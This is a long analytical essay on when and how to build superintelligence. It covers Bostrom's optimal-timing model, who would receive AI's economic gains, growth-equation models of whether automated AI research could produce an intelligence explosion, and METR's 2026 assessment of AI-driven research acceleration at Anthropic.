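Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient can wait for a better surgeon, but might die first. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 more years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, then launching gives people more years than never launching when:

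**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%**

This does not make a 97% risk acceptable, because people could also wait while researchers reduce it. Bostrom's formula for the best wait is:

**t\* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]**

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1/40) before a successful launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after it. If the figure in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best.

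Suppose that launching superintelligence today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year (r ≈ 0.105). The best time to launch is then in 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%, but about 21% of the people alive today have died. Someone alive now therefore has a 64% chance of benefiting from superintelligence, compared with 50% if it is launched immediately. Waiting longer lowers that chance, because the additional deaths from ordinary causes outweigh the further reduction in risk.

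Nineteen percent is far more than the one in ten million that Price suggested as a crude limit. But at the same pace of safety work, reaching his limit would take about 146 years, and by then everyone alive today would be dead. Anyone who demands near-certainty has to explain why people alive today should accept that, or how safety work could go much faster.

The table shows how other assumptions change the wait when safety work still cuts the risk by 10% a year. The figures come from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

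| Assumptions about the value of life | Wait if today's risk is 20% | Wait if today's risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same discount, but life after superintelligence is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| The same discount and better life, but extra years matter less the longer a life already is | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

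Two other assumptions matter more. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the 97% threshold would fall to 33%, and the 9.4-year wait would roughly double. Bostrom's constant death rate also overstates how many people would die during the wait. A rate of 1/40 means 2.5% of people die each year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.8% a year. His rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years. With a constant rate of 0.8%, the formula gives a wait of about 20 years instead of 9.4. The death rate would rise as people aged, so a realistic answer lies between the two.

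The decision to count only people alive today has drawn the most criticism. If future generations count, extinction is much worse and a delay of a few decades is easier to justify. A commenter on the forum version objects that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replies that he does not, all things considered, endorse counting only living people, but thinks that view could be part of a more plausible one. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, adds that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. His guess about what people would accept is untested, but the objection doesn't depend on it, because Bostrom's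 comparison with an operation leaves out the patient's consent.

Bostrom summarises the practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then being ready to pause before using it at full scale. Researchers could learn most at that point because they could test the actual system. He expects safety research to advance very rapidly for weeks or months, then fairly fast for about a year. A hard takeoff makes this plan difficult because the best time to pause would be the same months in which research was accelerating. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could move the work into military projects or less cooperative countries, and says his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

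### Discrimination that investigators can test

Algorithms may also help reduce discrimination. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that discrimination by software can be easier to prove than discrimination by people. A recruiter who rejects an applicant may lie about the reason or not know it. An investigator can test software by changing one detail of an application and seeing whether the decision changes.

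The investigator can also look for the cause. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the program that scores applicants from the program that uses past data to build it. Records of the second program show what data its developers supplied and what they chose to predict, such as which salespeople would bring in the most revenue. If women score lower, the investigator can work out whether the data, the choice of target or something outside the software explains the gap.

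An algorithm can sometimes correct for human bias. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendations for students of one race. A college's program can detect that those students do better than their letters suggest, but only if its data include race. More accurate predictions could also help disadvantaged groups. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a study of New York courts which found that an algorithm could, in principle, let judges jail 42% fewer people before trial with no increase in crime. The biggest benefits would go to Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten jail inmates.

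Gao and colleagues' hiring audit supports the claim about detection, because it found racial gaps of less than one percentage point. Finding the cause is harder with a general-purpose language model, because nobody trained it specifically to predict job performance, so there is no hiring target to inspect. Correction has also been less successful, since most of the newer models in the audit still treated the two groups unequally.

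Kleinberg and colleagues also say that companies must keep their training data and other records and make them available for testing. Without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. The rules therefore have to be introduced with the software, and writing them is part of the statistician's first job. None of this requires superintelligence, since investigators could already test the simpler algorithms of 2019. The argument supports using testable software in hiring, but it gives little reason to hurry towards much more powerful AI.

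### Who would receive the gains

Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not survive a long delay. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the worst-off, would have a reason to hurry. But this assumes that the benefits would reach those people, and Bostrom's paper sets aside the question of who profits.

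The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz doubt that this will happen automatically. Korinek writes in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* that American output per person has roughly doubled since 1980, after adjusting for inflation, while the median wage has risen by barely 10%. Technology is not the only possible cause, but the gap shows that a country can become much richer without its typical worker earning much more.

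Korinek and Stiglitz want governments to steer innovation towards AI that makes workers more productive. For example, a headset that guides a less-skilled worker through a complex task could raise that worker's pay, while a self-driving lorry replaces the driver. Governments could encourage products like the headset by taxing labour less and funding different research. According to the summary *AI development toward benefiting workers and empowering citizens* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu has also called for AI that benefits workers, and for people to control their own data.

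In the model in *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026), steering technology becomes more valuable at first as technology reduces the value of human labour. Past a critical threshold, the benefits of steering decline and governments should rely more on redistributing income. In a gradual transition, a government could steer first and then prepare to redistribute. In a hard takeoff, the economy might cross the threshold within months. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI could go from a toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses" in the several years it can take Congress to act.

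Anyone who wants to build first therefore needs legislatures to solve one social problem beforehand, namely how to share the gains. One of Korinek's proposals, a "Seed Universal Income", suits a sudden transition fairly well. It would pay everyone an amount that rises automatically with non-labour income. Legislators could introduce it while the payments were small, and would not need to pass another law during a takeoff.

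Poor countries face a harder problem because the owners of the most profitable AI may live elsewhere and pay taxes there. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that automation could reverse the gains developing countries have made from joining the world economy. They expect AI to reduce the need for labour and to benefit a few winners, mostly in rich countries. This is the opposite of the catch-up growth that Amodei hoped for, and neither outcome is inevitable.

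Amodei shares some of these worries. He told an interviewer that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power AI companies had gained (Fortune, 2026). He also fears a concentration of wealth "that will break society", and he and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). But the donors would still decide who benefits. Stiglitz expects economic inequality to increase political inequality (Gioino, 2026, *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job*). If he is right, governments may find it harder to tax the winners after a takeoff than before one.

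### Problems that persist for lack of power or will

Many injustices continue even though people know how to reduce them. Amodei acknowledges that existing treatments have not reached everyone who needs them. An employer can already hide applicants' names from a screening program, and a government can already require bias tests. A more intelligent AI could suggest better methods, but it would not by itself give the employer or the government a reason to use them.

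New technology can reduce the political will needed to solve a problem. Amodei gives the example of mobile phones, which began as a luxury and became cheap so quickly that most people now have phones of similar quality. A cheap one-dose cure would likewise need less money and organisation than lifelong treatment. AI could help people complete confusing forms to claim public benefits, but that wouldn't be enough if the government wanted to pay fewer claims.

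Building first is therefore most promising for diseases, which almost nobody wants to preserve, and least promising for surveillance and concentrated power, because the people who benefit from them could use the new AI too. Unfair hiring falls in between. Few employers gain from rejecting good applicants, but they save money by not checking their software. Better AI could make those checks almost free, though someone would still have to make employers run them and act on the results.

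## Whether automated research outruns diminishing returns

How soon AI could make those checks almost free depends partly on whether a growing automated workforce can outpace the rising difficulty of new discoveries. After full automation, progress speeds up if it can and slows down if it can't. Much of the technical disagreement over whether the transition will be sudden or gradual is about which of these will happen.

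### The growth equation

In their report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a simple example to show how automated research could either outrun diminishing returns or succumb to them. A company starts with one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month. Each doubling of AI's efficiency lets the company run twice as many researchers on the same chips. The first doubling takes two papers and therefore two months. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need three months to write the six papers for the second, four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 for the third, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the second takes a month and a half, the third takes just over a month, and all later doublings would fit within eight months of the start.

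Chan and colleagues express the same idea with an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

**dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. This version assumes that chips and data never run short.

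Under full automation, the researchers are copies of the AI, so E rises with A. If the software becomes twice as efficient to run, the company can run twice as many copies. If it becomes more capable instead, the number of copies stays the same, and Chan and colleagues have to assume that the gain is worth a proportional number of extra researchers. They admit that this may be wrong. In both cases E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

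**growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ**

The growth rate rises as software improves if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. It stays constant if r is exactly 1 and falls if r is below 1.

In their worked example, Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, which means that the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of training. Nine doublings then take:

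**4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months**

By that point progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. At ten times the speed, a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

A modest change in the exponents reverses the result. If λ is 0.70 and β is still 1.01, r is about 0.69 and each doubling takes 24% longer than the last.

| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
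| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 6.9 months |
| Sixth doubling | 1.1 months | 4.5 months | 13.2 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 25.1 months |
| Time for all nine | 17 months | 3.4 years | 9.3 years |
| Improvement after 17 months | About 500-fold | About 14-fold | About 8-fold |

However, progress could still be very fast for a while with r below 1. The example starts from today's pace, but millions of automated researchers might start much faster. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.9 but software initially doubles every three days. The first year would bring 30 doublings, or about five years' worth of progress at the 2025 rate. Progress would then slow to about a year and a half's worth in the second year and about one in the third, but courts and legislatures would still have to cope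 with the first.

### How researchers have estimated r

Before full automation, r is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of published papers in each field as a proxy for research effort, and compared its growth with growth in the efficiency of the field's software.

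The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three fields. But the 90% ranges are wide: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1.

The data have several problems. Data on one field's papers leave out ideas that came from other fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", which let information skip layers of a network, an idea that owes much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software improvement for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

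If the supply of chips stopped growing, r would probably be lower than past estimates suggest. Researchers made these advances while their supply of chips was growing rapidly, and some methods, including the transformer, bring large gains only with large amounts of computing power. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Making AI more capable might also add more to research than a proportional increase in the number of researchers.

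Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, using OpenAI's computing power and staff from 2022 to 2025 in place of papers. In continuously compounded annual rates, computing power grew by about 1.3, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. They gave computing power about two thirds of the weight, so the figures imply:

**r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96**

This estimate of r is slightly below the threshold, though the method leaves out academic research that OpenAI drew on. Including that research would probably raise r, because academic research has grown more slowly than OpenAI.

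The speed of the acceleration would be uncertain even if r were known. Chan and colleagues took their λ of 1.40 from the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but Ho and Whitfill call a λ above 1 unrealistic. Ho and Whitfill hope that their data give a better estimate of the ratio of the two exponents than of either one alone, but the time to a tenfold acceleration depends on the difference between them. If λ were 0.6 and r were still 1.39, a tenfold acceleration would take about three years instead of 17 months.

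Davidson and Tom Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), built their estimate from a figure of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusted it in five steps:

- They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable researchers.
- They raised it to 4 to include improvements after initial training.
- They cut it to 3, because the supply of chips for experiments would no longer grow.
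- They cut it to 1.7, because each new scale of hardware had given researchers a fresh supply of easy discoveries, and that would stop.
- They cut it to 1.2, because returns would have worsened by about 2030.

Davidson and Houlden allow for an r anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. Their final estimate is above 1 only because the first two steps nearly triple the original one, and those steps rely on small experiments, studies of human productivity, and judgement. The third step reduces r by a quarter to allow for a fixed supply of chips, but Ho and Whitfill calculate that the reduction should be about two thirds. With that larger cut and no other changes, Davidson and Houlden's final estimate would have been about 0.5.

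### Whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips

Ho and Whitfill base their larger cut to r on Cobb-Douglas, a standard economic formula. They estimate that 1% more computing power adds about 0.67% to a company's effective research effort, while 1% more labour adds about 0.33%. With ten times as much labour and no more chips, the company's effective effort only roughly doubles. Multiplying r by labour's 0.33 cuts it to a third, so the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6.

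Ho and Whitfill derive the weight on computing power from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries. Computing is 59% of those two combined, but its share rises to about 75% if, among other changes, only research staff are counted and their shares in the company are added to their salaries. Ho and Whitfill use a figure between the two. They assume that the share of spending on each input reflects its contribution, as it would in a competitive market, and that the weight stays the same even when AI makes research labour extremely cheap.

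Whitfill and Wu examined that last assumption by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily a company can replace computing power with labour. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully, and an r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is below 1, extra researchers eventually have to wait for chips, and an explosion would require β below zero, meaning that ideas became *easier* to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because people could then have caused an explosion without help from AI.

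The study used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It measured how much more computing power the companies used per employee when wages rose relative to the price of computing power.

In the first version of the model, all computing power counts equally. Its price fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought much more of it per employee. That gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which suggests that researchers can easily make up for a shortage of computing power.

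The second version counts only experiments close in size to the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their research budgets to computing power, as they would if researchers could achieve little without large experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the company also runs more experiments.

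The two versions therefore reach opposite answers from the same spending history, and the data are not good enough to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the ratio of research computing to training computing, OpenAI's 1:3 in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so that version could be badly wrong. The first version has better data, but its result is also uncertain, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently.

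Whether automated research outruns diminishing returns depends partly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that more efficient software reduces the computing power any given experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. But if useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models, better software doesn't let researchers run more of them, because companies use the same gains to build more powerful models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Nobody knows whether the same approach would reveal which new methods work best on much larger models.

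A shortage of chips could also prevent endless acceleration while still allowing a very fast transition. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a formula in which σ is about 0.83, so labour can only partly replace chips. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast, completing a year's worth in 12 days. This limit assumes that chips and labour have equal weight in the formula. If chips had Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds, progress would be at most about eight times as fast. The maximum speedup shrinks towards none as σ approaches zero.

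### Research tasks that AI cannot yet do

In the growth equation, better AI is equivalent to more AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model.

The paper's alternative model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. Greater efficiency is like having more researchers, but it doesn't help with tasks that none of them can do. A company that improved only efficiency would soon have more than enough labour for the automated tasks and would have to wait for people to do the rest.

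Whether this stops the acceleration depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. If people's share of the work halves from 5% with each new generation of AI, the twentyfold limit rises to 40 times, then 80. In July 2026, Davidson, Houlden and the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek published a model of research on both software and hardware. According to Chan and colleagues, it shows that fast enough automation in both fields could in principle cause explosive growth even while some tasks remain hard to automate. But nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate or how much they would delay everything else. The result also depends partly on better hardware, which arrives much more slowly than better software.

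### Why the length of each round matters

In the growth equation, software improves continuously, but real AI development happens in rounds, some of which include months of training. Ord worked out what difference this makes.

Ord writes the equation as dA/dt = kA^r, so his r is the exponent 1 + λ − β, not the ratio λ/β. Both are above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. They happen to be about 1.39 in Chan and colleagues' example, but they usually differ. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.5, the ratio would be 1.2 and Ord's exponent would be 1.1.

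When Ord's exponent is above 1, the equation has a vertical asymptote, a date on which A becomes infinite. In Chan and colleagues' example, that date comes about 19 months after the start, two months after the ninth doubling. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. The asymptote mainly shows that something outside the equation must limit A's growth before that date.

Ord's example of growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote is:

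**dA/dt = A log A**

Under this equation, each doubling adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. The second, third and fourth doublings take roughly 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 as long as the first. The total time for all the doublings is unlimited, so A never becomes infinite, although it grows extremely fast. In Chan and colleagues' example, the second and third doublings take 0.76 and 0.58 times as long as the first, and the whole series adds up to only about four times the length of the first doubling. A log A growth could occur if A were the number of automated researchers and each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of that number because they learned from one another's work.

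With a continuous equation, this outcome requires a fairly special formula, but it is the normal result of faster-than-exponential growth if each round takes some minimum time. If every round takes three months, for example, only four fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite however large the gains are. An asymptote requires the rounds to shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a limited period. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 of a year and so on would all fit into two years, but the total length of rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on would grow without limit.

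Rounds of fixed length rule out an asymptote, but there could still easily be a hard takeoff. Suppose, as a made-up example, that A starts at 2 and each three-month round adds the square of A's current value. In one year, A grows from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3.2 million.

Ord considers a less extreme course plausible, in which the rounds get shorter and growth speeds up as AI takes over the work. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles at a very fast but steady exponential rate, then slows as AI approaches some upper limit. He adds that even a constant tenfold speedup would bring a decade's worth of progress every year.

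Davidson and Houlden also allowed for training time. They assumed that each time the pace of software progress doubled, training runs had to become half as long, and that shortening them would use up one doubling of software efficiency. On their rough central figures, the pace then doubles after every six such doublings instead of every five. This changed their overall results by only one or two percentage points. The adjustment assumes that training can keep getting shorter, whereas Ord expects it to reach a minimum.

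Ord's results also imply that no estimate of r can establish whether growth has an asymptote, because that depends on the returns at every level of A, including levels that no AI has reached. An r above 1 today is some evidence that progress would accelerate after full automation, but it doesn't show for how long. Ord therefore recommends tracking how long each round takes and suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report it.

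### The threshold before full automation

AI could also start to drive acceleration while people still do part of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham, Whitfill and seven other economists, defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as the point at which AI is enough to speed up progress even if outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, do not grow. The leading companies now add staff and chips every year, so faster progress alone does not show that they have reached this point. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time, which is much stricter than defining it as years of progress compressed into months.

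Chan and colleagues consider self-sustaining acceleration necessary for an explosion driven by software alone. Citing the same economists, they say that AI's contribution has not reached the threshold for such acceleration but that newer systems are probably getting close. Naam, however, used the economists' model to argue that the feedback loop was five to ten times too weak. The loop's strength changes as AI takes over more tasks, so a loop that is far too weak one year could be much closer to the threshold the next.

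The economists also include a financial feedback loop. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data and could relieve the shortages that hold research back. This makes long-run acceleration more likely, but it would add little to a takeoff lasting a few months, because companies need time to collect the revenue and install the chips.

To find out how close the threshold is, researchers would need to know how companies divide their research budgets among people, chips for experiments and chips for running automated researchers. Most of that information is available only inside the companies.

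### The odds of fitting years of progress into one

Davidson and Houlden combined their estimates in a simulation that begins when a company fully automates AI research. They assumed that the company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They then ran the simulation many times, drawing different values for three main quantities:

- **The initial speedup:** software progress immediately becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
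- **The returns to research effort:** r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **The room for improvement:** software can improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

The table gives the resulting odds that software improvements alone will compress a given amount of overall AI progress.

| Progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
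|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

About three years passed between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. If a similar advance happened within four months, legislatures would have very little time to respond.

The 60% estimate for more than three years' progress in one year depends heavily on the initial speedup. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently produced half of all AI progress, so an eightfold speedup in software makes overall progress about four times as fast, even with no new chips. At that rate, a company could make more than three years' progress in one year without any further acceleration. Ten years' progress in one year usually also requires r to stay above 1 for a long time. Someone who doubts that r is above 1 therefore has more reason to reject the 20% estimate for ten years' progress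 than the 60% estimate.

Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of the initial speedup on several rough sources. Five AI researchers gave answers implying roughly a tenfold speedup in software progress when asked about the total effect, and 28-fold when asked about its causes separately. A simple economic calculation gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI might already have made the easiest improvements before full automation. When they modelled a gradual handover to AI over five years, the chance of ten years' progress in one rose to about 30%, but they also used more generous values for r and the room for improvement.

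Some of Davidson and Houlden's assumptions are cautious, such as a fixed supply of chips. But they also assume that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe, and that σ is exactly 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates. Both assumptions raise the odds. If researchers can't make progress without more large experiments, the odds should be much lower. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

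These odds apply only after a company has fully automated AI research. If that happened two years into the statistician's hiring project, there would be about a 40% chance that the fastest year afterwards brought less than three years' worth of progress from software. Her audits would go out of date faster, but she might still have time to finish some useful work.

### An experiment that would narrow the range

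The most useful experiment would measure how much research slows down when researchers have fewer chips. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. A company could give similar teams their full budget, a third of it or a tenth for several months, while keeping staff and AI help the same.

Existing guesses about the result differ widely. AI researchers interviewed by the *AI 2027* team expected to make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. That slowdown implies a weight of about 0.22 for computing power in the Cobb-Douglas formula, which lowers Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r from 1.2–1.9 to about 0.9–1.5. If the weight is two thirds instead, progress would be 79% slower and r would fall to 0.4–0.6. Even an imprecise experiment could distinguish between these two slowdowns.

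The company should also vary the number of AI agents per team while keeping the chips for experiments constant, because an explosion driven by software would add labour without adding chips. It would then need to test each team's best methods on much larger models, since teams with small budgets might otherwise appear to do well by finding improvements that work only at small scale. These final tests are expensive, and few organisations have enough chips to run them. Governments could pay for the tests or ask the leading companies to run them and publish the results.

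## What measurements inside AI companies show

METR investigated Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and found that the company's progress had roughly doubled. Nobody outside the AI companies has better evidence on how strong the feedback loop now is, but most of what persuaded METR is secret.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

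For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave the team free use of its models.

The headline estimate is for well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell clearly whether the answer is right. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on these tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous and said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

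The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

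The interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The newest models also score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes further gains hard to detect.

The estimate also depends on the starting point. If Anthropic had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, an ordinary pace afterwards would look like a speedup. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The team offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case the company sped up by less than 1.9 times. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

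Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the data then no longer fit the view that Anthropic made a single jump in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise carried on as before. Someone could argue for that view from public models alone.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the added speed, progress without AI would run at about 1.2 times the old pace, and AI multiplies that pace by about 1.7. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but thought factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and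 that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

People still direct the work. METR found that AI could not yet, entirely by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that its willingness to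 criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The doubling deserves more trust than the 80% because readers can examine and dispute the index behind it. They have to take METR's word for the 80%, and METR itself calls that judgement substantially uncertain.

### From doubled progress to tenfold faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. So argues Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her inference has three steps, each with its own assumption:

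1. **Software has sped up by more than the total.** Cotra treats a model's capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so software had to supply all the extra progress. If software used to supply between half and two thirds of progress, it must now be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3, because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
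2. **Researchers have sped up by more than the software.** Better software takes both researchers and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally in a Cobb-Douglas formula and that only labour has accelerated. The speedup in labour then has to be the square of the speedup in software, or 4 to 9 times.
3. **The speedup has to keep growing.** Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, while Anthropic's human workforce grows at roughly its old rate. AI therefore has to help more and more just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary speedup at about 10 times.

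Cotra compares a tenfold speedup in this sense to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Such a speedup differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way.

Cotra's second step affects the answer most. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of one third for labour, the range of 4 to 9 becomes 8 to 27. The researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought chips mattered much less, and their answers imply a range of only 2.4 to 4.1. Keeping her equal weights but starting from the all-developer estimate of 1.4 instead of a doubling gives about 3.

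A high estimate of how much faster researchers have become is less alarming than it sounds. An estimate of 27 times implies that a 27-fold speedup only tripled the pace of software progress, and the more labour it took to double that pace, the less the next increase in labour will add.

### What staff believe and what they produce

Cotra notes that her figure is consistent with Anthropic staff's own estimates. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, respondents estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

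People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that the results provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

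The obvious remedy is a randomised trial in which developers use AI for some tasks but not others. METR started a new one in August 2025. But *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would have underestimated its effect. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

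Output is another place to look. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out what this meant for research as a whole. He supposed that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI helped with nothing else. The same Cobb-Douglas formula then gives:

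**speedup in research output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8**

The figure barely changes under different assumptions about how well extra code can substitute for other work. Researchers kept coding until they had produced eight times as much code, which suggests that the extra code was worth something. If it had been useless without a matching increase in everything else, sensible researchers would have switched to other tasks much earlier. The figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code more than important code.

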